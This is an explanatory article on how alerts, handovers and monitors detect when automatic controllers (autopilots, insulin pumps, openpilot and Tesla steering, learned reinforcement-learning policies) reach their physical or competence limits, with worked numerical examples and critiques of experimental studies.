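The FAA's repeated warnings about nuisance alerts are easier to understand with numbers. Suppose a fleet's controllers reach a limit 1,000 times, and in 10 of these cases the crew needs to act. An alert catches 95% of those 10 and also sounds in 5% of the other 990. This looks like a good detector, but it produces 9.5 useful alerts and 49.5 useless ones, so it is right about 16% of the time. In general,

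$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where *p* is the share of limit contacts that need action, *s* the share of those that the alert catches, and *f* the share of harmless contacts that set it off.

| Alert | Useful alerts | Useless alerts | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds at every contact | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Catches 95%, sounds for 5% of the rest | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
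| Catches all, sounds for 5% of the rest | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| Catches 95%, sounds for 1% of the rest | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |

Reducing alerts in harmless cases makes the alert much more trustworthy, whereas catching the last few dangerous cases hardly changes this. That is why the monitor suggested for the CSeries is useful. If 900 of the 990 harmless contacts are rolls that the pilot commanded, and the monitor recognizes all of them, 90 harmless contacts remain. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, these produce 4.5 useless alerts, and 68% of all alerts are correct.

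Whether crews would find the alert a nuisance depends on how often it sounds as well as on the percentage. If the 1,000 contacts are spread over 10,000 flights, there is an alert on about one flight in 170. A pilot who flies 400 times a year would hear it two or three times a year and would get a useful alert about once every two and a half years. Pilots may tolerate that if checking takes a few seconds. With ten times as many contacts per flight, the same detector would sound about twice a month, and pilots would soon expect it to be wrong.

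### More time to decide: insulin pumps

The same problem arises, over hours instead of seconds, in the hybrid insulin pumps worn by people with diabetes. The pump reads a glucose sensor and adjusts background insulin automatically, while the wearer still enters meals. Some pumps alert the wearer, or leave automatic mode, after delivering insulin at their maximum automatic rate for a long time.

An insulin pump can reach its maximum for several reasons. The wearer may have eaten more than they entered, and their glucose level will probably come down without further action. The tube may be blocked, so the insulin never reaches the body. Or the sensor may read too high, making the pump give insulin that the wearer does not need. The controller's output looks the same in all three cases.

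Waiting before sending an alert helps to separate blocked tubes from harmless cases. In an invented example, an insulin pump reaches its maximum 1,000 times, 10 of them because of a blocked tube, and 950 of the 990 harmless cases end within three hours. If the pump sent alerts immediately, 1% of them would be correct. If it waited three hours, 10 of the 50 alerts, or 20%, would be correct, but a wearer with a blocked tube would have gone three hours without insulin.

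Leaving automatic mode is a more drastic step than an alert. In the 40 remaining harmless cases, it would switch off a controller that was still working, possibly while the wearer was asleep. If the tube was blocked, leaving automatic mode would not restore the supply. It would help directly if the sensor was reading too high, because the automatic control would then be causing the danger. There is therefore good reason for a pump to alert first, and to leave automatic mode early only when the automatic control itself appears to be doing harm.

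### Why disconnection is a late signal

The crew of Comair 3272 got their first alert and lost the autopilot's correction at almost the same moment. The earlier heading example, in which the autopilot saturates after 100 seconds, shows how much the timing of a disconnection matters.

Suppose the autopilot disconnects when the heading is 5° off. This happens about 31 seconds after saturation, when the disturbance has grown to 1.31° per second. The autopilot is still cancelling 1° per second of that, so the aircraft is turning off course at only 0.31° per second. When the autopilot disconnects, the rate jumps to 1.31° per second, and a pilot who needs three seconds to respond starts from a heading that is 9° off. If the autopilot had handed over at half effort, after 50 seconds, the same pilot would have started from a heading 1.6° off.

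Disconnection is not a suitable first warning that the autopilot is running out of authority. It makes more sense when a pilot takes hold of the controls, because it is very hard to ignore and it stops the pilot and autopilot from working against each other. Investigators wanted it after Nagoya for the second reason.

When manufacturers show that a pilot can recover from a failed flight control, the FAA asks them to allow for delays in recognizing the problem, reacting to it and operating any system that disconnects the failed part. A pilot taking over when the autopilot reaches a limit also needs time to recognize the problem and react. An alert before the handover gives the pilot that time while the autopilot is still controlling the aircraft.

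### A trigger based on the control margin

Eraslan and colleagues tested whether the control margin could set the time of the handover. They call it *capacity for maneuver*, a term they take from Woods and others. For each actuator, the margin is

$$c = 1 - \frac{|u|}{u_{\max}}$$

where *u* is the present action and *u_max* the actuator's limit. An unused actuator has a margin of 1 and a saturated one has 0. If an aircraft is using 60% of its elevator and 90% of its ailerons, the margins are 0.4 and 0.1, and the smaller one counts.

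Their trigger does not wait for the margin to become small. It responds when the margin changes unusually fast:

$$F = \frac{r - \bar r}{3\sigma}$$

Here *r* is the margin's rate of change, and *r̄* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that rate in simulated flights. A filter smooths *F* to imitate the lag in human perception, and the handover begins when the result reaches 1 or −1, which means the rate has to be three standard deviations from its mean.

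This trigger suits sudden faults, because it can fire while most of the margin is left. It also ignores a heavy but steady load, but it is less suited to slow masking. In the harsher of the two tests, *r̄* was 0.028 and *σ* was 0.038 per second. With those values, the autopilot in the heading example, which loses a steady 0.01 of its margin per second, would have an *F* of about −0.33, and the trigger would stay off all the way to saturation. On Flight 006 the autopilot went from 7° to 20° of wheel in 40 seconds, which would have given an *F* of about −0.37 with the same settings. An airliner in calm cruise would normally show much less variation than the test aircraft, and a smaller *σ* would make the trigger more sensitive. Even so, a designer worried about ice or slowly growing thrust imbalance would want a second trigger based on the margin itself.

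A threshold of three standard deviations may also be less strict than it sounds. If the rate were normally distributed and the system took one independent reading per second, fault-free flight would set off the trigger about once every six minutes. The filter makes these false alarms rarer, but the experiment does not show by how much, because every test run included a fault.

### Fifteen people and a sudden fault

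The participants sat at a laptop with an ordinary joystick. An orange line with a circle moved up and down the screen, and the task was to keep a blue ball, which stood for the aircraft's nose, inside the circle. An autopilot did this until a sound signalled the participant to press a button and take over. Each person had a briefing, a demonstration and three 90-second practice runs before the tests. Each test lasted 180 seconds.

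The harsh fault made the simulated aircraft respond only a fifth as strongly to the controls and added a 0.2-second delay. Fifteen people, one of them a pilot, took over after an alert. In one run the alert came at the moment of the fault, in another 1.1 seconds later, when the margin-based trigger fired, and in another 5.5 seconds after the fault.

| | Autopilot alone | Alert at 0 s | Alert at 1.1 s (margin-based) | Alert at 5.5 s |
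|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 478 | 354 | 348 | 383 |
| Transfer disturbance | – | 82 | 26 | 216 |
| Time from fault to takeover | – | 0.98 s | 2.12 s | 6.64 s |
| Margin score | 8.92 | 6.80 | 7.06 | 6.84 |

The clearest result is that people coped with the fault better than this autopilot, whose settings were fixed. Tracking error was 27% lower with the margin-based alert than with the autopilot alone. The difference between 354 and 348 is not significant, as the researchers say. The late alert looks worse, but the standard errors are about 15, so even a gap of 35 is not conclusive without a person-by-person comparison.

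Participants performed equally well with alerts 0 and 1.1 seconds after the fault, which is still a good result for the trigger. An alert at the exact moment of a fault is possible only in an experiment, where the researchers know when the fault will happen. A real system has to detect the fault first, and this trigger did so quickly enough that the delay did not measurably reduce performance.

### What the transfer figures measure

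The drop in transfer disturbance from 82 to 26 looks much more impressive. It suggests that a short wait makes the handover smoother than an immediate alert, and the researchers conclude that the pilot may not need to act instantly. However, their measure compares the tracking error in the 10 seconds before the fault with the error in the 10 seconds after it, regardless of who is flying.

After the late alert, the autopilot flew for 6.6 of the 10 seconds, so much of the 216 may be the autopilot's own error under the fault rather than a bump when the person took over. This affects the comparison between 82 and 26 less, because people flew for most of the time in both cases. The gap between those two figures is also large compared with the standard errors, which are below 1.5. The slightly later takeover seemed to help, but the experiment does not show why. A fault's effects may be easier to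 correct once they are visible on the screen.

The test with a milder fault shows the problem with the measure more clearly. Only three people took part, and the alerts came at 0, 6.2 and 10 seconds. The transfer disturbances were 209, 203 and 196. The lowest figure, for the latest alert, describes the autopilot and includes no handover, because the participants took control 11.06 seconds after the fault on average, when the 10-second measurement period was already over. It therefore can't be used to judge how smooth the handover was. The tracking errors, measured over a longer period, are more informative. They were 236, 217 and 259, against 408 for the autopilot alone, though three people are too few to rank the alert times.

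A computer also calculated the trigger and played a sound, so the participants never had to watch the margin. The experiment therefore tested when to alert people, not whether they can judge a margin themselves. Most of the participants were students doing a single task without distractions, and they knew an alert would come. Their reaction time of about one second is probably much shorter than that of an airline pilot in the middle of a checklist. Eraslan and colleagues call the work a first step and want larger studies with experienced pilots in realistic simulators.

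### A large margin is not always good

In the harsh test, the autopilot acting alone kept the largest margin, 8.92, but had by far the largest tracking error. The researchers explain that it failed to use its actuators effectively against the fault. A controller that does too little keeps plenty in reserve, so a supervisor who watched only the margin would have thought this one was doing best.

A margin display therefore needs to show the control error as well as the remaining actuator margin. A small error with a shrinking margin suggests masking, while a large error with no margin left suggests saturation. A large error with plenty of margin means the controller is responding badly. A prompt takeover may help most in this case, because the pilot still has the actuators' full range to work with.

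(The scores themselves are useful only for comparison. With the formula and settings in the paper, no score could exceed 1.33, so the published values of 7 to 9 must include some scaling that the paper does not mention.)

### A supervisor who adjusts instead of taking over

In their other design, Eraslan and colleagues left the autopilot in control throughout. The supervisor watched the margin and set how strongly the autopilot should avoid its limits. The autopilot was an adaptive controller flying a detailed simulation of an F-16 fighter.

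The design treats the last quarter of each actuator's range as a buffer. If the autopilot's command *u* goes beyond 75% of the range, the system reduces it to

$$u' = \frac{u + 75\mu}{1 + \mu}$$

with both commands in percent, and *μ* a number that the supervisor sets with a lever. For a command of 120%, a *μ* of 1 gives 97.5%, a *μ* of 5 gives 82.5%, and a *μ* of 20 gives about 77%. A higher setting keeps more in reserve for the next fault, but the aircraft can no longer do everything that the original command asked. The autopilot therefore also relaxes the target it is trying to follow. The researchers call this *graceful command degradation*.

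Ten people from the first experiment took part. Their screen showed graphs of the margin, the tracking and the degradation of the target. The test had two faults, which cut the effectiveness of the controls to 20% of normal and then to 15%. A sound and a coloured line marked each fault, and the colour showed how severe it was. In training, they had learned the best lever setting for each severity, and had practised with pairs of faults because the best settings for single faults did not work for pairs.

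| Design | Margin score | Degradation of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's setting plus estimate of the fault | 1.21 | 0.0025 |
| Supervisor's setting only | 1.16 | 0.0025 |
| Adaptive autopilot alone | 0.92 | not applicable |
| Same buffer, fixed *μ* of 50 | 0.81 | 0.0342 |
| Optimal controller | 0.84 | not applicable |

With a supervisor, the autopilot kept more control capacity in reserve and gave up less of its target. The optimal controller and the fixed-setting controller both failed to respond properly to the second fault. The adaptive autopilot repeatedly saturated when it ran without a supervisor.

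The tracking results also favour the supervised designs, but some of these comparisons are doubtful. Before any fault, the altitude error was 0.006 with a supervisor and 24.1 with the adaptive autopilot alone. A difference of about 4,000 times in normal flight suggests that the errors were measured differently. The controller with the fixed setting is a better comparison because it had the same error as the supervised designs before the faults. The faults increased its altitude error by 0.10, compared with 0.0036 for the design with a supervisor and an estimate of the fault.

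The computer, not the participants, supplied that estimate, with an error of 0.2, as large as the effectiveness remaining after the first fault. To get the results without the estimate, the researchers reran the simulation with the lever settings the participants had already chosen. The top two rows of the table therefore compare two versions of the software, although the paper labels them as pilots with and without awareness of the situation.

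It is also unclear how much the human contributed. The fixed setting of 50 was far outside the participants' range of 1 to 20, so a more moderate fixed value might have done much better. The colours showed how severe the fault was and the training supplied suitable settings, so a simple table in the software could perhaps have chosen the settings as well as the participants did. A fairer test would be to remove the coloured lines and see whether people can judge from the margin alone how serious a fault is and how much of the target is worth giving up.

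## Learned controllers at their physical limits

The F-16 autopilot in that experiment was an adaptive controller. Engineers had written the rule it followed, and only some of the numbers in the rule changed during flight. In *reinforcement learning*, training produces the rule. A program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called the reward. Training adjusts a neural network so that it chooses actions that earn more reward. Engineers call the finished network a *policy*, and its parameters normally stay fixed once it is in use.

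If damage halves a control surface's effect, an adaptive controller changes its parameters until the aircraft responds normally again, while a fixed policy keeps applying the same rule. How well that works depends largely on whether the policy's training included anything similar. But both kinds of controller act through the same valves, motors and control surfaces as any other, and these saturate in the same way.

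### Watching the actuator from outside

A monitor for saturation therefore doesn't need to understand the controller. It compares the command, the delivered action and the limit, whatever program computed the command:

| Command | Delivered | Limit | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | Range in reserve |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.0 | Close to the limit |
| 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Saturated, 0.4 short |
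| 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | Actuator failed or still catching up |

The control margin that Eraslan and colleagues used, one minus the share of the range in use, also works unchanged for a neural network.

Finding the right limit to compare with can be harder. *Openpilot*, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system, uses a limit of 25° per second on how fast the steering angle may change in some Subaru cars. Its developers say this figure isn't exact and the car's real limit probably depends on the total change in angle over a longer period. A monitor that relied on the figure could report saturation a little too early or too late.

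### How adaptation extends the masking

Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, describe an adaptive controller that rescales the pilot's command. For a single actuator, and without the part that feeds back the aircraft's motion, their rule is

$$u = \hat{\lambda}\,L\,y, \qquad \text{effect on the aircraft} = \lambda\,u$$

where *y* is the pilot's command, *L* a fixed gain and *λ* the actuator's effectiveness, which is 1 when it is healthy. The controller adjusts the multiplier *λ̂* by comparing the aircraft with a *reference model*, a calculation of how the aircraft should respond. If the elevator has lost half its effect, *λ* is 0.5 and the ideal *λ̂* is 2. The elevator then moves twice as far as before, and the aircraft pitches as the pilot expects.

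A simple controller can do this. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues tested three adaptive controllers in flight for NASA, with simulated failures and damage. The simplest had only one adjustable parameter for pitch and one for roll.

A fixed controller with an integral term can also compensate for a weakened actuator, as long as the load is steady. But it will respond more slowly to anything new, which a supervisor might notice. Suppose the corrections made by the autopilot in the heading example have only half their usual effect. The autopilot has to command twice as much correction, so it saturates after 50 seconds instead of 100. With fixed settings, the heading settles 0.2° off instead of 0.1°. An adaptive autopilot that has finished adjusting brings the deviation back to 0.1°, which removes a small clue for the supervisor, but it still saturates after 50 seconds.

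The multiplier itself could serve as an indicator. A rise from 1 to 2 suggests that the actuator has lost half its effect, so a turn that used to take 40% of the aileron's range now takes 80%. But the multiplier can be wrong even when the aircraft is flying perfectly. The mathematics guarantees that the aircraft will eventually follow the reference model, but not that the controller will find the true effectiveness. If the commands hardly vary, several values may work equally well.

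Habboush and Yildiz's guarantee also applies only to an aircraft whose control surfaces always have enough range. Their equations include a stop on the pilot's stick, but no stop on the actuator that the adaptive controller moves.

Openpilot monitors some of the parameters it adapts. It estimates the car's steering ratio, tyre stiffness and steering-angle sensor offset from how the car responds to steering, and raises an alert if any of these estimates leaves a plausible range. Bad wheel alignment is one possible cause. The alert can tell the driver to take control immediately and give the reason as "paramsd Temporary Error". Paramsd is a part of the software, so the message won't mean much to a driver who doesn't know the code.

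### Flying while the controller adapts

A pilot may be flying the aircraft while an adaptive controller is still adjusting. For *Adaptive Controller Effects on Pilot Behavior*, NASA researchers had people fly with an adaptive controller while control surfaces failed, and varied how long the controller took to adapt. The longer it took, the larger the errors in pitch and roll were, and the more the pilots moved the stick. Both measures were also higher while the controller was adapting. Vertical speed and deviations in altitude and course increased during the failure, then slowly returned to their earlier levels.

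The researchers concluded that an adaptive controller should adapt as fast as possible. This is good advice for keeping the aircraft on its path, but errors and stick movements don't show whether the pilots understood how much control they had left. Those errors and movements are also among the few signs to a pilot that something has failed. A controller that adapts in half a second would remove most of these signs, so the pilot would depend more on a separate indication of the loss.

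The pilot's behaviour might provide a sign that a controller has reached its limits. Trujillo and Gregory, in *Wetware, Hardware, or Software Incapacitation*, present two methods for predicting a pilot's stick input while the aircraft's dynamics are changing, and for detecting changes in how the pilot flies. If a pilot started to make much larger corrections than predicted, the aircraft might have become harder to control, or the pilot's workload or engagement might have changed. The software would have to distinguish between these causes. It also would not work while an autopilot was flying, because there would be no pilot input to measure.

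### A required action of 1.4

Comparing command with delivery can also fail for a simpler reason, which is that a trained policy may be unable to command more than the actuator can deliver. Suppose a disturbance requires a correction of 1.4 on a scale where the actuator's maximum is 1.0. An ordinary controller may command 1.4, and a monitor then detects a gap of 0.4. But designers often pass a neural network's output through a function that squashes any number into the permitted range, commonly the hyperbolic tangent, which turns 1 into 0.76, 2 into 0.96 and 3 into 0.995, and never quite reaches 1.

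| Required action | Ordinary command | Gap | Squashed output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0 |

These illustrative outputs are for a policy that acts correctly. In the last row, the actuator delivers everything the network commanded, but this is far too little.

Reading the network's output before it is squashed would not reliably restore the gap. During training, values of 3 and 6 at that point have practically the same effect on the machine, so nothing teaches the network to produce a larger value when the requirement is 1.4 than when it is 1.0.

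A monitor can still treat an output near 1.0 as a sign that no margin is left, but it must also measure the result to tell whether the action is sufficient. In the heading example, an autopilot at full authority holds the heading against a disturbance of 1.0° per second, but when the disturbance is 1.4° per second, the aircraft turns off course at 0.4° per second. Plant operators make the same judgement from their three numbers when they see that a valve is fully open and the temperature is still rising.

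### Policies that use the extremes all the time

Some policies also produce outputs near 1.0 when nothing is wrong. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) examines why trained policies so often choose the largest or smallest possible action. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*, and a household thermostat that switches the heating fully on or off is one example.

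Part of the explanation comes from optimal control theory. At any moment, one more unit of action is worth some amount *b* in future reward. If actions cost nothing, the best action *a* is the one that maximises *b* × *a*. That is always the maximum if *b* is positive, even if *b* is tiny. A cost on actions can change this:

| *b* | No cost | Cost equal to the action's size | Cost equal to its square |
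|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, the best action grows with the need until it reaches the limit, so it gives some indication of how much margin is left. With no cost, the best action is 1 in every row, so it doesn't indicate the margin.

The researchers then restricted policies from four reinforcement-learning methods to full force in one direction or the other. In simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk or swinging a pole up on a cart and balancing it, the restricted policies generally did about as well as the usual ones. The usual policies could choose any force in between, but on several tasks they mostly chose the extremes anyway. The pole task was an exception because its reward includes a penalty on actions. There, the usual policy used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to keep it balanced.

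Adding such a penalty is a common remedy, but it has drawbacks. On a simulated four-legged robot, it made the movements smaller and smoother but could reduce the score on the original task. When rewards were rare, a penalty on actions could also keep an ordinary policy from learning the task at all, because the policy saved effort instead of exploring.

These 2021 simulations are better evidence of what training tends to reward than of how deployed machines behave. Seyde and colleagues point out that energy and maintenance costs influence the choice of controller on real robots. Still, a designer who wants a saturation alert should first check how often the policy reaches the limit during normal operation.

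For a policy that switches constantly, the average action over about a second is more useful than the action at each moment, because the machine's inertia smooths out the switching and the machine responds roughly to the average. The average is 0.4 if the policy spends 70% of its time at +1 and 30% at −1, and 0.9 if the split is 95% to 5%. If the policy stays at +1, it cannot push any harder in that direction. A margin based on the average would work, but it would respond more slowly than one based on a single command.

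An alert for rate limiting would be harder to fix. The aileron in the earlier example can move at 130° per second, so it needs 0.3 seconds to go from 20° one way to 20° the other. A policy that switched its command between those positions ten times a second would keep the aileron constantly at its rate limit.

### Openpilot's steering alert

Openpilot avoids the capped-output problem by dividing the work between a neural network and an ordinary controller. The network, trained on recordings of millions of miles of driving, predicts where the car should go, and the controller then determines how to turn the steering. According to *comma steering control*, comma.ai's description of a dataset, the planner's request for sideways acceleration has no upper bound, while the steering torque runs only from −1 to 1. The rest of the software can therefore still read a request that exceeds what the steering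 can deliver.

Comma.ai deliberately limits how sharply its system can steer. Its *Safety* requires that the car never change its path too quickly for the driver to react. Under its limits, the car takes 0.9 seconds of maximum actuation to move 1 metre sideways, which is about 2.5 m/s² if the acceleration is constant. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the tightest curve the system could follow would have a radius of about 360 metres, although a driver could turn the wheel further. The company's *Limitations* lists sharp curves, such as motorway ramps, among the situations in which the limited steering torque can keep the system from working as intended.

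The ordinary controller, not the network, detects saturation. Qodo's *Testing Lateral Control Saturation Behavior in openpilot* reproduces a test of this detection for a Honda Civic, a Toyota RAV4 and a Nissan Leaf, each with a different type of steering controller. The test sets the speed to 30 m/s with the driver not steering, repeats an extreme steering request 1,000 times, and checks that the controller reports saturation.

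In this state, openpilot shows the driver "Take Control", with "Turn Exceeds Steering Limit" below it, and plays a repeating sound. This is only a warning, so openpilot keeps steering. When the steering becomes temporarily unavailable, openpilot can instead show "TAKE CONTROL IMMEDIATELY" and begin to switch itself off.

This message is clearer than most of those in the aircraft cases. It gives the cause and the action to take, and the existing steering continues while the driver reacts. But it comes late. If the curve needs 0.5 m/s² more sideways acceleration than openpilot can produce, the car drifts outwards by 25 centimetres in the first second and by a metre after two. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has only 85 centimetres on each side, so it would start to leave the lane in less than two seconds.

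The software could warn the driver earlier by using the planned path to compare the curve ahead with the steering limit, much as a ship's consequence analysis checks a failure that has not happened yet. A wrong estimate of the curve would cause false alarms, but a slightly early warning on a ramp would barely inconvenience the driver.

### Two limits in a Tesla

Tesla's Autopilot appears to respond quite differently to two similar steering limits. *APP_w041_autopilotRateSaturated*, a listing by Tessie, a third-party app for Tesla owners, describes an alert that appears when the steering would have to move too fast. The driver sees "Autopilot limited" and "Steering rate saturated", and Autopilot continues with reduced functions. Tessie's *APP_w040_autopilotAngleSaturated* describes what happens when Autopilot requests a larger steering angle than the car permits at its current speed. Autopilot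 disengages with a chime and no text.

If the listings are accurate, the driver gets an explanation while Autopilot is still helping but not when it stops. The chime is easy to notice, but the driver could think Autopilot disengaged for some other reason. A driver who must immediately steer more sharply may not need an explanation first, but would probably want one before switching Autopilot back on for the next bend.

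The listing for the rate alert also gives two different conditions. The description compares the *requested* rate with the maximum, while the stated cause compares the *current* rate over the last 250 milliseconds. The difference matters because the movement of a steering system held at its maximum doesn't show how much more the software requested. Tessie classes both alerts as extremely rare, at under 0.01%.

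### Monitors that overrule the policy

A *runtime safety monitor* is a separate program that checks each action before it reaches the actuator and replaces any that could be unsafe. Designers write its rules by hand and keep them simple enough to test thoroughly, which is rarely possible for a large neural network. Openpilot includes checks for excessive actuation, and comma.ai bans people from its servers if they publish a modified version that disables or weakens those checks.

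Consider a policy that drives a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The braking it needs to stop in time is the square of the speed divided by twice the distance. If the brakes can deliver at most 6 m/s², the monitor can calculate how much of that is necessary:

| Distance to obstacle | Braking needed | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 2.0 m/s² | 33% |
| 60 m | 3.3 m/s² | 56% |
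| 40 m | 5.0 m/s² | 83% |
| 33 m | 6.0 m/s² | 100% |

If the policy has not braked by 40 metres, the monitor overrides it and brakes, because closer than 33 metres even full braking can't prevent the collision. The calculation uses only the speed and the distance, so it gives a control margin even if the policy's output is capped or jumps between extremes. The calculation can still be wrong on an icy road, where the real maximum deceleration might be 2 m/s² and braking would have had to start by 100 metres.

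The monitor's interventions also signal a limit. If the policy chooses an action of 1.0 and the monitor permits 0.6, there is again a gap of 0.4 between command and delivery. The policy has reached the limit of its control authority, which the monitor sets, even though the actuator has not saturated.

A supervisor who sees only the result may not notice that the monitor is correcting the policy more and more often, because the machine stays safe. The monitor masks the policy's problem just as an autopilot masks a failing engine. If the monitor normally intervenes once in 10,000 actions and this rises to once in 100, then the conditions have changed, the machine has deteriorated, or the policy is making worse choices. The supervisor would want to know in any of these cases, and the software can detect the rise just by counting interventions.

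The count of interventions needs a baseline, because a policy may trigger its monitor routinely. If engineers train a policy with the monitor in place, and the monitor trims every excessive action without affecting the reward, training does not discourage those actions. Engineers could then infer little from a single intervention, but a change in the frequency or average size of interventions would still be informative.

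### A data centre's cooling

Google has used a learned controller to cool some of its data centres. In the version Google described in 2018, neural networks predicted every five minutes how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The system then selected the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met the operators' safety constraints. The local control system checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out, and the operators could switch out of AI control at any time.

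Google's account covered what the operators could do in more detail than what they could see. A useful screen would show at least which constraint is limiting the controller and how often the local system rejects an instruction. Like a refinery optimiser, the controller looks for the cheapest settings, so it will often end up at a constraint, and that alone should not set off an alarm.

It matters more whether the limit stops the controller from cooling less or from cooling more. On a cool night, the controller might save energy by letting the cooling water get warmer than the operators allow. The limit then uses some extra electricity but does no harm. On a hot afternoon, the chillers might be running at full power while the servers are still at their normal temperature. The screen could show "at limit" and a good room temperature in both cases, but the operators would need to prepare to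 reduce the load only on the hot afternoon.

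## Learned controllers at the limits of their training

A steering motor at full torque or a chiller at full power has no capacity left, and a monitor outside the controller can detect that. A learned controller can also fail while its actuators have plenty of capacity left, because its training did not prepare it for the situation. Its *competence limit* is the boundary beyond which its choices are no longer reliable, even though its actuators could carry out better ones.

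### A bend in low sun

Suppose a neural network steers a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) from camera images, and the steering can produce a sideways acceleration of up to 2.5 m/s², about what openpilot allows. A bend with a radius of 600 metres needs 30²/600 = 1.5 m/s², or 60% of that maximum. On a clear day the network commands 60% and the car follows the bend. One evening, low sun washes out the lane markings, and the network computes that the road is straight and commands no steering. The car drifts towards the outside of the bend and crosses the 85 centimetres of room beside it in about 1.1 seconds.

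The control margin is 0.4 on the clear day and 1, the best possible value, in the glare, even as the car leaves its lane. A saturation monitor would therefore not detect the failure.

The autopilot that Eraslan and colleagues tested against a sudden fault also kept a large margin while it tracked badly, but its tracking error revealed the problem. Here, the network estimates the car's position in the lane from the same blinded camera, so the computed error is also near zero. This failure is more like that of the pressure gauge that stops at 10 bar, except that an engineer can look up the gauge's limit but not the network's.

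| | Saturation | Competence limit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the boundary lies | Known from the design, or measurable in a test | Not exactly known; depends on combinations of light, road and traffic |
| Distance to it | Present action compared with the maximum | No direct measure, only indirect scores |
| Output on crossing it | Stays at the maximum | Can be any ordinary value |

The contrast is less sharp in practice than in the table. Control authority changes with speed, ice and damage, so the saturation boundary is often also an estimate. The output of a network at the limits of its training sometimes changes too, for example by jumping between two answers from one image to the next, which a driver might feel in the steering wheel. In the example, however, the output settles on the wrong answer without such jumps.

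A learned controller's competence may decline gradually rather than end at a sharp limit. A network might misread the lane in one image out of 100,000 in clear weather, one in 1,000 in light haze and one in 50 in strong glare. The limit then depends on the error rate someone is willing to accept. It may also not match the limits of the training data, since networks handle many scenes unlike any they were trained on and sometimes fail on ordinary ones.

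### Asking several networks

Engineers have looked for quantities that could stand in for the missing limit switch. One is disagreement. They train several networks for the same task, each from a different random start or on a different part of the data, and give all of them the same image. If the networks command *u₁* to *uₙ*, with the mean *ū*, the disagreement is the standard deviation

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-\bar u)^2}$$

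In an invented example with five networks, the bend needs a steering angle of 2.0° in every row:

| Conditions | Commands | Mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.0°, 2.1°, 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.0° | 2.0° | 0.07° |
| Some markings visible | 2.0°, 0.5°, −1.0°, 3.0°, 0.5° | 1.0° | 1.54° |
| Markings washed out | 0.0°, 0.1°, −0.1°, 0.0°, 0.0° | 0.0° | 0.07° |

An alert set at 0.5° catches the case in the middle row but misses the one in the last row, where the error is largest. The method assumes that networks that have not learned what to do will make different mistakes. This is reasonable when each network fills a gap in the training data in its own way, but it fails when all five are missing the same information, as when glare blinds the camera, or have learned the same wrong habit from the same recordings. The ship's consequence analysis has the same weakness when all four thrusters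 depend on one cooling pump.

### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A detector of unfamiliar inputs ignores the commands and compares the image with the training images. It reduces each image to a list of numbers, called features, often taken from an inner layer of the network. If the features *z* vary independently of one another, the simplest distance from the training data is

$$D^2 = \sum_k \left(\frac{z_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

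where *μ* and *σ* are each feature's mean and standard deviation in training. (When features vary together, the Mahalanobis distance corrects for that.) Take just two features, brightness and contrast. An image that is 3 standard deviations brighter than usual, with contrast 2 below, has a *D*² of 9 + 4 = 13. If both features are normally distributed, only 1% of ordinary images exceed 9.2, so an alert set there would sound.

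The designer has fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% of familiar images, but this does not determine the miss rate, because unfamiliar inputs can be easy to handle and familiar ones can be hard. A road lined with strange sculptures is unfamiliar but easy to drive. Low sun is familiar to any network trained on a large fleet's recordings, yet it can still make the lane markings invisible. Adding more glare to the training data could even cause the detector to miss more of these failures, since it would then treat glare as normal whether or not the network had learned to cope with it.

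An alternative is to train a detector on labelled examples of fog, glare or dust. It can then recognise those conditions even if they are common, but it is not trained to respond to a condition that nobody labelled.

### Intervals with a guarantee

The third substitute has a mathematical guarantee, which makes it attractive and also easy to misread. *Conformal prediction* turns a network's single answer into a range. The designer sets aside, say, 999 labelled images that the network did not train on, computes the network's error on each, and sorts the errors. For an interval that should contain the right answer at least 95% of the time, the rule is to take the error at position

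$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = 1000 \times 0.95 = 950$$

If the 950th smallest error is 0.3°, the network's answer of 2.0° becomes 1.7° to 2.3°. This interval has the same width for every image, so it gives no warning. Designers therefore usually divide each error by an estimate of the image's difficulty, such as the disagreement between networks, so that the interval widens on hard images. A car could then alert its driver when the interval became too wide to keep the car in its lane.

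The guarantee requires the new images to be *exchangeable* with the 999, which roughly means that they come from the same mixture of conditions in no special order. The guarantee is also an average over that mixture. Suppose 2% of the driving is in glare. The intervals could miss the right answer 4% of the time in clear weather and 54% of the time in glare, and the overall miss rate would still be 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 54% = 5%. Separate calibration for glare would fix this if the software could detect glare.

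All of these methods also have to work many times a second. A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in 1,000 produces 36 false flags an hour. In practice, these would come in bursts, because consecutive images are similar. If the designer requires a flag to persist for one second before the system alerts the driver, most false flags disappear, but a car at 30 m/s travels 30 metres in that time. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to judge without knowing the delay, and a rate measured on one road with one camera may not hold on another.

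### The US investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

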